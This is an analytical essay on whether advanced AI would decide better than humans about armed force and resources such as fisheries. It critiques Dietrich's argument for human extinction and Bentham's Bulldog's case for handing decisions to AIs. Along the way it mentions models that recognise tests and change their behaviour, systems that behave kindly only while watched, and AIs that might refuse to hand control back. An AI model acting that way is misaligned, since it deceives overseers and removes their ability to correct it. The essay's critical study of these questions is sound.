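# Would advanced AI make better decisions than humans about the use of force and the care of natural resources?

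## What would count as a better decision about force or resources?

Whether advanced AI would make better decisions than humans about the use of force and the care of natural resources is a question in AI ethics and governance. It draws on two much older subjects, the restraint of war and the management of resources such as fisheries, forests and water. Some writers think machines would do better than people have at both, and a few of them would give machines the final say. Critics reply that a skilful decision-maker can still pursue the wrong goals. The two camps often mean different things by "better than humans".

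### Today's systems and the advanced AI of the arguments

Most AI systems in the news are language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. Once trained, they can answer questions, reason through problems and, when given tools such as a web browser, take actions. An agent is any system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model with tools can be an agent, and so can a much simpler program that decides how much to fish in a simulated sea.

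In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for the results of its actions, and the system gradually learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns more reward. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson describes a famous example from the board game Go. The company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any record of human games, by playing itself 4.9 million times and keeping what led to wins. It then beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to nil.

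The arguments for letting AI decide mostly concern systems with broader abilities than a Go program or a present-day language model. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual tasks, including planning and acting over long periods. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Today's systems outdo specialists at some tasks and fail at others that look easier. Two of their faults matter a good deal for decisions about war or food supplies, and both appear in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press summary of an assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Models still sometimes state falsehoods as fact, though less often than before, and some can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. So a good test result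 from a current model is weak evidence of how a future model would behave, and may be weak evidence of how the same model behaves outside the test.

### Force

Force means armed action by states or organised groups. The resort to force is the decision to begin or threaten such action, usually made by a head of government or a cabinet. Conduct in war covers every later decision, down to whether a lieutenant fires on a particular lorry.

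*Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation, outlines separate legal rules for resorting to force and for conduct during war. The United Nations Charter bars states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence, except in self-defence or when the UN Security Council has authorised it. International humanitarian law governs conduct, and it binds every party whatever the cause of the war and whoever began it. An army can therefore fight lawfully in a war that was illegal to start, or commit crimes in a legal one. Even if an AI system picked targets more carefully than any soldier, that would not show whether it would keep a country out of a war.

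Distinction is one of two legal tests for conduct that come up constantly in debates about military AI. It requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC's *The Principle of Distinction* applies the second condition to a civilian undersea cable that carries military traffic. The cable appears to contribute to military action, but if the data would take another route once it was cut, it is doubtful that cutting it offers a definite advantage, and without one the cable remains a civilian object. To judge whether the cable is a military objective, an attacker therefore needs to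 know how the network behaves as well as how to recognise a cable.

Once a target has passed the first test, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a battery parks one ammunition lorry beside a crowded market. The lorry is a lawful target, but a strike at noon would probably kill dozens of shoppers to destroy a few hours' supply of shells, and few commanders would defend that. The same strike might well be lawful at three in the morning, when the market is empty. The ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) also lists a duty of precaution. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm, so a commander who could wait until night has a reason to do so.

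No treaty sets how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so the law relies on a person's judgment. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality*, which deals with cyber attacks in particular, describes the standard as what a "reasonable commander" could foresee, meaning someone with military training and experience who uses in good faith the information reasonably available. The commander must weigh foreseeable indirect harm, such as harm to people who depend on a system that the attack disables, against the military advantage, which excludes political, economic and psychological gains.

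### Stewardship, and one fishery worked through

Stewardship means using a resource so that it and the life that depends on it persist. Most of the hard cases involve common-pool resources, which many people can use and where whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest. In *Sustainability is possible despite greed* (2017), von der Osten, Kirley and Miller add that it is hard to keep anyone out. A fishery has all of these features, and its arithmetic is simple enough for it to serve as a standard example.

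Ecologists often describe the growth of a fish stock with the logistic formula:

*G = rN(1 − N/K)*

*N* is the present stock, *K* is the carrying capacity (the largest stock the water can support indefinitely), *r* is the growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful, and *G* is the amount the stock adds in a year. With a capacity of 1,000 tonnes and a growth rate of 0.4 a year, a full stock adds nothing, because the bracket comes to zero. At 750 tonnes the stock adds 75 tonnes. It adds the most at half its capacity, where growth is 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes.

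The sustainable yield is the amount that people can take each year without shrinking the stock, and so it equals the growth. Its largest possible value in this fishery is 100 tonnes a year, at a stock of 500 tonnes. (The general expression is *rK*/4.)

Now let the boats take 120 tonnes every year, starting from that most productive stock.

| Year | Stock at start (tonnes) | Growth | Catch | Stock at end |
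|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 120 | 480 |
| 5 | 418 | 97 | 120 | 395 |
| 10 | 280 | 81 | 120 | 241 |
| 13 | 137 | 47 | 120 | 64 |
| 14 | 64 | 24 | 88 | 0 |

The stock loses only 20 tonnes in the first year, but a smaller stock adds fewer fish, so the loss grows each year. In the fourteenth year, the boats can catch only 88 of their usual 120 tonnes, and that leaves no fish. By then they have caught 1,648 tonnes. A fleet taking 100 tonnes a year would pass that total in year seventeen and still have its fishery intact.

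If the stock started untouched at 1,000 tonnes, it would still collapse, but not until the twenty-sixth year. After ten years of overfishing, it would stand at about 538 tonnes, still above its most productive level. The catch would not have fallen, so someone who tracked only the catch would think the fishery was healthy.

According to *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025), if a constant quota is above the critical value, the catch exceeds growth at every stock size and the stock goes extinct. *Stability analysis and optimal control of the logistic equation* (Lemos-Silva, Vaz and Torres, 2024) examines what happens on either side of each balance point and shows that even a quota of exactly 100 tonnes is unsafe. If a bad winter cuts the stock from 500 tonnes to 450, growth falls to 99 tonnes while the boats still take 100, so the stock keeps shrinking. With a quota of 75 tonnes, the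 stock settles at 750 tonnes and recovers from any shock that does not push it below 250.

A rule that keeps the boats' effort constant does better. The boats take a fifth of whatever stock there is, so the catch shrinks automatically after a bad year. Lemos-Silva and colleagues prove that under such a rule the stock returns to its balance point from any positive starting level, provided the fraction taken is smaller than the growth rate. In this fishery the balance point is 500 tonnes and the yearly catch there is 100 tonnes, the same as under the fragile quota.

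In real waters, capacity and growth rate shift from year to year, and nobody can count the fish. The formula also covers only one species. A fleet could hold the stock at 500 tonnes indefinitely and have a sustainable yield, but this wouldn't be good stewardship if the seabirds that used to live on the other 500 starved.

### Four parts of a decision

Suppose that an inspector arrives at this fishery and finds the boats landing 120 tonnes a year. Any of four faults could explain it.

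The manager may have lacked knowledge. If she believed the growth rate was 0.5, the formula would give her a limit of 125 tonnes, and a quota of 120 would look cautious. Or she may have had the right figures but made a mistake in calculation, for example by assuming that an untouched stock of 1,000 tonnes must add more each year than one of 500. The problem may also be coordination. If ten boats land 12 tonnes each, every skipper might know the limit, but one who stayed in harbour all year would go broke and only bring the total down to 108 tonnes, which is still too much. Finally, the problem may be the decision-maker's aims rather than its skill in pursuing them. An owner who would rather have money now than fish later could knowingly wipe out the stock.

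Better surveys help with the first fault and better computers with the second. The third needs agreements that the skippers can enforce. None of these corrects the fourth fault, bad aims, which skill can make more dangerous. A general who wants to drive the inhabitants out of a border province might have accurate maps of every village and well, work out the order of attack that leaves the fewest escape routes, and keep three allied militias exactly on schedule. His knowledge, calculation and coordination would all be excellent, and the people of the province would be safer if he were less competent.

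Von der Osten and colleagues produced a mild version of this in a simulation where software agents harvested a shared stock that grew logistically. In each round, every agent chose how much effort to put in and received a proportional share of the catch, less a fixed cost per unit of effort. Agents could see the state of the stock and the group's total effort, but not one another's choices. They learned from a reward that mixed their own profit with the health of the stock, in proportions that the researchers varied. The test was fairly demanding, since only 7% of the possible effort choices were both profitable and sustainable under the chosen settings. The agents learned to keep the stock near its best level even when most of the reward came from profit, but when all of it did, they depleted the stock in the long run. Both the agents and the fishery were highly simplified, so the exact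 reward mix at which depletion began means little for real fisheries. The comparison is still instructive because the agents differed only in what they had learned to pursue.

The people who design an AI system's training choose what to reward, and that choice can go unnoticed while the stakes are low. AlphaGo's designers rewarded winning and ignored the margin. Simpson notes that the program would therefore choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a crushing one. This doesn't matter in Go, but it would matter a great deal to a commander if a planning system had learned to maximise the chance of taking a hill without giving any weight to the soldiers or villagers killed on the way.

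The four parts are not always easy to separate, as proportionality shows. Estimating how many people are in the market, and what the blast would do to them, takes knowledge and calculation, and a machine might well do it better than a tired officer. Judging whether that harm is "excessive" also requires a view of how much a civilian life weighs against a military gain, which more data will not supply.

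### Better in which role, and better than whom?

An AI system can take part in a decision in at least three ways. As an adviser, it recommends and people decide. A fisheries ministry might ask it for a quota, or a military headquarters might ask it for possible courses of action. As a delegate, it decides by itself within bounds that people have set and can withdraw. For example, it might open and close fishing grounds each day under a yearly cap set by the ministry. As the final authority, it makes decisions that nobody can overrule. Giving AI systems this authority over important decisions is usually called handoff.

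Military writers use related terms. Simpson calls a human "in" the loop when a weapon system needs explicit human authorisation before it engages a target, "on" the loop when a person monitors the system and can step in, and "off" the loop when the system selects and engages targets with no further human action. These terms describe a weapon in use, so they do not exactly match the three roles. An officer who sends out an off-the-loop drone has still chosen the time and area, so the drone is a delegate, though delegating this much is alarming. It would have final authority only if no officer could decline to send it.

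A system's formal role can also differ from its actual one. In the match against Lee Sedol, a person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board but only carried out the moves shown on a screen. A commander with an AI adviser is supposed to have more freedom than that, but the most valuable advice may be the kind she cannot check. Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance", after the thirty-seventh move of the second game, which expert commentators took for a mistake and which AlphaGo had given a one-in-10,000 chance of being played by a human. A commander who rejects whatever advice she does not understand loses much of the benefit, but if she accepts all of it, the AI in effect makes the final decisions.

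The other half of the phrase "better than humans" is just as loose. The humans might be any of these:

- an ordinary person with no special training;
- a trained expert, such as a fisheries biologist or the law's "reasonable commander";
- an institution, such as a ministry or a general staff, with its specialists and procedures and also its politics;
- people assisted by AI.

A fair comparison needs a human baseline, the result that people achieve on the same task with the same information. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a system sets a fixed quota of 90 tonnes for the fishery above. It easily beats a skipper who takes 120 tonnes, but loses to a biologist who takes a fifth of the stock each year, lands 100 tonnes and faces less risk from a bad winter. It also beats a ministry whose biologist recommends 100 tonnes but whose minister, with an election coming, approves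 110.

How good the system has to be depends on its role. Suppose its recommendations are badly wrong once in two hundred times. That could be an excellent record for an adviser to competent people, who would catch some of the errors and could stop following its advice when it was doing badly. If the system had final authority over launching missiles, the same error rate would eventually cause a catastrophe. Anyone who argues for handing over a decision also has to show that the system would do better alone than the last comparator on the list, people deciding with its help. That comparison is the relevant one because a system good enough to take over a decision could also advise the people who make it now.

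## Why do some people expect AI to decide better?

People who expect advanced AI to decide better than humans tend to point to human failings. In the Milken Institute's *Fear of the Machine?*, writers from finance and genetics imagine that machines, "unburdened by the petty cravings" that hold people back, could become "better stewards of life". Their condition is that the machines follow a code that puts something other than profit or power first, and meeting it is most of the difficulty.

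Some writers argue that AI could make better decisions in one particular area. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could fight more lawfully than frightened or angry soldiers, and the scientist James Lovelock thought superintelligent machines would protect the living planet because they would need it themselves. There are also two broader arguments that machines could be morally better than people in general, one leading to human extinction and the other to people handing decisions over to machines.

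### Dietrich's argument for replacing humanity

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), argues that people should build morally better machines and then die out. He defends the same view in *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans are destroying much of the rest of life on Earth, and they routinely harm one another.
2. Evolution built this behaviour into people, so education will not remove it.
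3. People could build machines with human intelligence and the good human traits, but without the bad ones.
4. Whatever is worth preserving in humanity, such as art and science, would survive in those machines.
5. So people ought to build the machines and then bring about their own extinction.

Few people would deny the first premise altogether, though how humans compare with other species is a separate question. The evolutionary premise needs more support. Dietrich limits it to common wrongs such as lying, theft, assault, discrimination and murder, and leaves out people like Hitler, whom he thinks science cannot yet explain. He traces the common wrongs to preferences that helped our ancestors leave descendants. He argues that a preference for one's own offspring explains why having a stepfather is the best predictor of child abuse, and compares this with langurs, monkeys whose males kill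 the infants of the male they displace. He attributes rape to the drive to mate. The preference for one's own group matters most for war. In his account, evolution favoured groups whose members helped one another and fought outsiders, so people inherited generosity and hostility together.

These examples are not enough to support his argument, because the best predictor of an outcome can still be a weak one. Suppose abuse occurred in one in a thousand households without a stepfather and twenty in a thousand households with one. The risk would be twenty times higher with a stepfather, but 98% of stepfathers would still have harmed nobody.

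Dietrich's own account of slavery is a bigger problem for his argument. He writes that a century and a half ago, whole societies thought slavery perfectly decent. Every country has since outlawed it, although it is still widespread. Six generations or so is far too short a time for evolution to have changed human nature much, so laws, arguments and upbringing must have caused most of the change. Dietrich accepts that people improve and says they will soon reach a limit, but he doesn't explain how to tell where that limit is. His evidence supports the claim that people have strong inherited tendencies to favour their own, but it doesn't show that those tendencies make much lower levels of violence impossible.

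The premise also applies poorly to the care of natural resources, since preferences for kin, tribe and mates do little to explain why a fishery is emptied. The ten skippers in the earlier example could all have been kind people, because their problem was coordination. Kind machines working for rival owners could face the same problem and might empty the fishery just as fast.

To keep humanity's good traits without the bad, Dietrich proposed in 2007 working out which algorithms govern the human mind, removing those behind our worst behaviour, and writing our best moral theories into the machines. That would mean choosing a theory, and later in the same article he predicts that even the machines won't know whether morality depends on the ends of an action or on the action itself. If he is right, their builders presumably couldn't settle that question either.

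By 2011 Dietrich's answer was sympathy. In his view, children grow up morally by realising that other people have hopes and fears like their own, and that since they themselves matter, other people matter too. He calls this the Copernican turn, because one stops being the centre of the universe. He thinks any machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious "for free", and that a moral machine would then complete the turn at once, which would give it sympathy for everyone. But he also says that sympathy is part of the turn and that intelligence alone does not supply sympathy, since plenty of intelligent people are evil. The machine would therefore need some sympathy to begin with, and he never explains where it would come from.

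AI designers don't have to copy evolution, so in principle they might be able to produce loyalty without hostility to strangers, even if natural selection could not. But developers don't assemble a language model's traits one at a time. The model learns from human writing, where patriotism and contempt for foreigners often appear in the same paragraph. Researchers would need to test whether later training can remove the contempt and keep the patriotism.

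Even if Dietrich is right about evolution and the machines, his conclusion doesn't follow. Kind and capable machines could live alongside people, restrain the worst of them and repair some of the damage. He would have to show that extinction is better than that, but he says only that our continued existence would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental". The principle that a species should make way once it can build a better one would also require the machines to make way as soon as they could design slightly kinder successors.

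Dietrich spends more time on a different objection, which he names after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems. Machines that inherited a purely scientific outlook might feel no awe, and so might make no art and no profound science. Dietrich replies that unsolved philosophical problems, such as consciousness and free will, would astonish machines as they astonish us. That may be true, but it only supports the claim that the machines' world would be a good one, and gives the people now alive no reason to give up theirs.

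### The argument for handoff

Similar premises can lead to a much less drastic conclusion, which is to keep the people and give the machines the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for this. The name is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. By "morally reflective" he means AIs that think carefully about ethics and sometimes change their values as a result. He wants them, rather than people, to make most high-stakes decisions:

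1. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers build them with moral aims in view and evolution had none.
2. AIs will become much better than people at working out what to do, in ethics as well as in science.
3. Rapid technological change will demand decisions too fast and too complex for people.
4. Any loss from people no longer deciding for themselves is small beside the gain from better decisions.
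5. So people should hand most high-stakes decisions to such AIs, once they meet certain conditions.

There are six conditions:

- **Alignment:** strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, either from good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from inspection of their inner workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a real interest in finding moral truths, and skill at it that professional philosophers could assess.
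- **No lock-in:** a willingness to revise their values rather than make them permanent.
- **Coherence:** preferences that stay consistent over time and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** enough for the decisions in question, and an immense lead over people before AIs take over most of them.
- **Testing:** a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

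He writes that Anthropic's model Claude is "not sufficiently coherent to be president", though if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Current models also struggle with long tasks. So the essay doesn't support handing decisions about force or food supplies to current systems.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks handing control to AI is worth the trouble because human control would waste nearly all of the future's potential value. Moral theories disagree widely about what the best world would be. Totalists, for example, think a population's value is its total welfare, while critical-level theorists count an extra happy life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold. A galaxy crowded with barely happy people might be nearly perfect on the totalist view and bad on the other. He guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would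 have less than a tenth of the value of a world run on the right one, and that a world like ours, which nobody steers by any moral theory, would have less than a tenth of that.

Multiplying the two guesses makes continued human control worth under 1% of the best outcome. If a failed handoff were worth nothing, even a 2% chance of reaching the best world would make handing off better than never doing so. If failure could fill the galaxy with suffering, which would be far worse than nothing, the handoff would need better odds. He doesn't recommend such a gamble, since people can wait and hand off later with better odds. But the case for handoff depends heavily on the two guesses, which nobody knows how to check.

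### Virtue, intellect and speed

The claim that AIs "could have arbitrarily great degrees of any virtue" is about what is possible in principle, and does not establish whether developers can produce virtue on demand. Bentham's Bulldog says that AIs are already "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people", but politeness in conversation requires no sacrifice from a model. Developers reward the conduct they can see, so a system that only sought their approval would behave like a kind one while they were watching, and some current models can recognise a test. He agrees that friendliness may be a façade and that nobody should hand over power until developers have solved the alignment problem. He denies that this counts against handoff in principle, since he says that within 500 years people will either know whether they have solved it or be dead. That is a reasonable defence of the conclusion,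 but it means that virtue is not a reason to expect handoff to go well until someone has proved that AIs have it.

Reflection also carries a risk. For two decades, philosophers have worked on evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that people have little reason to trust their moral beliefs because evolution produced those beliefs to help them reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that such arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values and could change an AI's values just as drastically. They think a complete approach to alignment must be able to handle these arguments. The arguments are also a problem for Dietrich, because natural selection produced our kindness as well as our cruelty. An AI that met the six conditions would change its values for good reasons, but before long only the AI might be able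 to tell the good reasons from the bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he would hand off only to AIs whose philosophical skill people had already confirmed.

That skill is hard to confirm, because nobody can check an answer in population ethics against a known result, as they can with a chess move or a forecast of next year's fish stock. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could ever build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He ranks current models below philosophy PhD students and above most undergraduates.

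Bentham's Bulldog has two main proposals for getting AIs to reason better about moral questions. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason rather than on whether they agree with the grader, and each generation of AIs then grades the next. This works only if judges can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that it would work well enough. In the second proposal, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those on moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best Kantian might argue as well as the best utilitarian, and that good methods in science may not be good methods in ethics. He still argues that AIs would probably come closer to the right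 answers than people do, though nobody can measure how close an answer is without knowing the right one.

If there are no moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AIs act as a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection, with seats in proportion to their support. One reader doubted that anybody has the necessary data about people's values, saying that other people kept explaining the reader's vote for Brexit and were always wrong.

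Of the reasons to expect AI to decide better, speed seems the most relevant to war. Some decisions may come too quickly for people, such as how to respond to an attack by another AI. This supports delegating such decisions to AI within limits that people set, but it is a poor reason to give up the power to set those limits. Other decisions in the essay, such as how to divide the resources of distant space, seem able to wait. The essay's answer is that people may not improve enough before the future becomes fixed.

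Nardo (2026) predicts in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* that AIs with human values might slow technological change soon after taking over, because they would judge the pace dangerous and would be better than people at negotiating a slowdown. The benefit of handing decisions to AIs would then be coordination rather than speed. Governments might be able to get some of that benefit by using AIs as negotiators and keeping the decisions for themselves.

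Bentham's Bulldog accepts a temporary period in which people decide with AI's help. Once AIs are clearly better, he says, a human veto would be like letting an amateur overrule the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The analogy works because the amateur and Carlsen both want to win. A veto is more valuable when people are unsure of the AI's aims. If a president can block a missile launch that an AI recommends but cannot order one alone, her mistakes will mostly be failures to launch.

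His better reply is that people would ignore the advice they most need. If AIs recommended drastic action to help wild animals, most voters would probably take no notice. People correct the errors they don't much mind correcting, so the errors left for AI will tend to be the ones people want to keep. This is plausible, but it also means that handing decisions to AI would make the most difference where people would say no if asked.

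### Who could change the AI afterwards?

Whoever controlled the AIs would control everything people had handed over to them. To prevent a power grab, Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build the AIs, or regulations that require them to be virtuous. Governments could also limit themselves to plans that the leading models from several companies all accept, with outside investigators checking for collusion.

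Most of the published criticism of the essay so far is in readers' comments on Forethought's newsletter, where the sharpest exchange is about control. One reader objected that states and companies can rewrite an AI's entire character, which nobody can yet do to a person. The author answered that AIs controlled by such owners presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so his proposal wouldn't cover them. The reader replied that a company could make its AI virtuous to win the handoff and then seize control of it. The six conditions don't prevent this, because they concern what the AI is like and how well it has performed, not who can alter it later. Agreement among several AIs would help if no one group could tamper with all of them and similar training hadn't given them the same blind spots.

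Handing power to AI could also lock in mistaken values, even if no one intends harm. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people have done this too, by keeping harmful institutions going for very long periods. He doesn't see why leaving power with humans, who may later hand it to AI, is safer than giving it to AI, which may later hand it back. If the handoff happens early, he wants a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, through which people could take back control. But that process would work only if the AIs, by then far more capable than people, complied, whereas people who keep power can hand it over whenever they like.

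Nardo thinks AIs might hand power back voluntarily, for instance if they concluded that the handoff was a mistake, and advises people to keep their own institutions in the meantime. A commenter on that post argued that keeping the institutions is not enough. People who only review an AI's plans don't practice making their own, and their loss of skill is hard to notice while the AI is doing well. A general staff that had only approved campaigns for thirty years would still have its building and its ranks, but might be unable to run or end a war.

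### Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

Political philosophers have long debated epistocracy, which Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* defines as rule by those who know best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for it: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Much of the case for handing decisions to AI is this argument with AIs in place of the elite.

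Many defenders of democracy deny that political questions have true answers, or that only a few people know them. David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but says it does not follow that they have authority over anyone. He calls this mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician, for example, may know exactly what her neighbour ought to eat but has no right to control his access to food.

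In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more votes, Estlund argues that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists are the right people to defer to. That doubt is enough, he says, to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept economists' authority. The same would surely hold for an AI if the only evidence of its wisdom were the word of its manufacturer and a panel of philosophers. Estlund does not think that all authority is illegitimate. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that his question about what gives experts authority is not rhetorical and may have a satisfactory answer in some cases. Anyone who defends handing decisions to AI therefore has to give one.

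Bentham's Bulldog bases his case mainly on how many digital minds could be affected. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human. If AIs took better care of those minds, billions would benefit for each person who lost a say, and he thinks that is plainly worth it. He adds that societies already keep children from voting and don't poll the uninformed on which cancer treatments to develop. However, children grow up and get the vote, and a cancer patient can refuse the treatment. His argument may still persuade someone who thinks rights can give way when the stakes are high enough, but not someone who thinks rights hold however many minds would benefit.

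The philosopher Jason Brennan offers a different answer in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He argues that citizens have a right that anyone who holds power over them be competent and use it competently, and that universal suffrage violates this right. His argument is that the incompetent should not have power, rather than that experts deserve it, so it gives little support to handoff in particular. A competent human government with good AI advisers would satisfy the right as well as an AI government would.

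The essay's most appealing comparison is with representative democracy, which it calls "a form of handoff" because voters let other people decide for them. The comparison has some merit. Estlund objects to epistocracy partly because, unlike majority rule, it formally and permanently subjects some people to the rule of others. Landa and Pevnick (2019) reply that even if this is a good defence of direct democracy, representative democracy is different, and they regard it as a defensible form of epistocracy. But voters choose their representatives, can dismiss them at the next election and can stand against them. Elected AIs, a possibility raised on Forethought's podcast, could keep much of this. They would then face the problem that made the author doubt human control, because an AI that acted on advice most voters rejected would lose the next election. If voters could not remove the AIs, the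 comparison with representatives would no longer hold.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes another route to handoff. He argues that if digital minds have interests, liberal principles require giving them political rights, and that they would eventually outnumber human voters. Each voter would have an equal say, so nobody would be formally subject to anyone else, which meets Estlund's objection better than any appeal to wisdom. However, the argument depends on whether digital minds can be conscious, which is an open question. A company that could copy voters could also win elections. And the argument no longer gives a reason to expect better decisions from AI, because neither people nor AIs would have to be wise to deserve a vote.

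He also offers a compromise in which people keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs direct what happens in the rest of the universe. This sacrifices little for most of his purposes, because nearly all matter and energy is outside the solar system. But humans would still decide how to handle every war and fishery, so the compromise gives up almost all of the improvement he might expect from AI in decisions about force and natural resources.

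### Which premises could an experiment test?

Good evidence could defeat either argument, for example by showing that AIs decide worse than people under realistic conditions. Evidence that AIs decide better would not be enough to prove either conclusion, because both arguments also depend on moral premises.

| Premise | Could an experiment test it? |
|---|---|
| Evolution limits how far people can improve | In part. Studies can measure what upbringing and laws change, but cannot find a permanent ceiling |
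| Developers can keep the good human traits and remove the bad | Yes, once people agree on which traits are good |
| AIs would act more virtuously than people | Yes for conduct, with much more difficulty for motives |
| AIs would be better at predicting consequences | Yes |
| AIs would find the right answers in ethics | No, because there is no answer sheet |
| Events will move too fast for people | In part. Exercises can time decisions, but people also influence the pace |
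| Better results outweigh the loss of a human say | No. This is a moral claim, though the size of the gain is a factual matter |
| Knowing better confers a right to decide | No. This is a moral claim |
| A species should make way for a morally better one | No. This is a moral claim |

The premise about virtue is harder to classify than the table suggests. Suppose a model being tested advises a government to spend a tenth of its budget on reducing the suffering of wild animals. One examiner might count the answer as moral insight and another as a malfunction, and repeating the test would not show which of them was right.

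## How does the human record compare with that of other species?

Dietrich's case for replacing humanity starts from the damage people have done to other life. Much of that damage is real, and some of it is very old. But calling humans poor stewards implies a comparison, and the obvious one is with other species that have been able to ruin a habitat.

### The loss of the large animals

Fifty thousand years ago, giant animals lived on every continent except Antarctica. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of land plant-eaters that weighed a tonne or more, including giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, mostly elephants and rhinoceroses.

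Small mammals, plants and insects lost very few species over the same period, which is strong evidence against climate as the cause. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe and killed off trees in Europe and molluscs in the Atlantic, but the big animals survived. Relatives of the elephant lived in North America for 16 million years, through every change in the climate, and then died out. The dates also differ from place to place. Australia lost its giant animals roughly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago, Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago, in each case after people arrived.

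Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, tested whether humans or climate better explained the extinctions. They identified 177 mammals of 10 kg or more that died out, worldwide or on a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They then calculated the share of large mammals lost in each of 229 regions, mostly the size of a country. If people were responsible, the losses should be heaviest where modern humans were the first humans of any kind to arrive, because the animals there had never met a human hunter. No region of sub-Saharan Africa, where humans and large animals evolved together, lost more than 13%, whereas Uruguay lost 78%. The history of human presence alone accounted for 64% of the variation between regions, and the best climate model accounted for 20%. When the researchers combined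 the two, temperature made a difference only in Europe and Asia.

The 64% measures how well a map of human history predicts a map of extinctions, not the share of animals that people killed. The map of human history has only three categories, so anything else that distinguishes Australia and the Americas from Africa could explain part of the match. The two papers also share an author, Jens-Christian Svenning, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

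Evidence from Australia also suggests that humans, rather than climate change, were mainly responsible for the extinction of large animals there. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues, 2016) compared 659 dated fossils with six climate records and found no link between the extinctions and climate. *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction in Australia* (van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues, 2017) tracked large plant-eaters by counting the spores of a dung fungus in seabed sediment from off the south-west coast. The spores fell from 9.7% of the pollen count to 2% between 45,000 and 43,100 years ago, long after the region had dried out.

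Archaeologists have found no Australian site where people slaughtered these animals in quantity. Van der Kaars and colleagues favour an explanation called "imperceptible overkill". Large animals breed so slowly that a species could disappear within a few hundred years if each person killed one juvenile every ten years. At that rate, a hunter would kill perhaps four in a lifetime and would have no way of knowing that his grandfather had seen more. If that is how it happened, greed had little to do with the extinctions, because the hunters didn't know they were causing them.

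Worldwide, there is a strong case that people were the main cause of the large-animal extinctions, but dissent is strongest about North America. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* found that the numbers of large animals there followed the climate and showed no relationship to the size of the human population. Critics replied that nobody has an accurate measure of how many people lived there at the time, but Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) stood by the result. *Rapid range shifts and megafaunal extinctions associated with late Pleistocene climate change* notes that archaeologists have evidence of hunting for at least six of the 36 kinds of large animal that vanished, and that many researchers now prefer a "one–two punch" of climate and people as the explanation. Climate change and people arrived in North America at almost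 the same time, so their effects are hard to separate there.

### Have extinctions slowed?

The next wave of losses came on islands. In *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, Hatfield, Allen and colleagues cite estimates that about 12% of the world's bird species have died out in the last 130,000 years, most of them on islands. Flightless birds had no defence against people or the rats that travelled with them.

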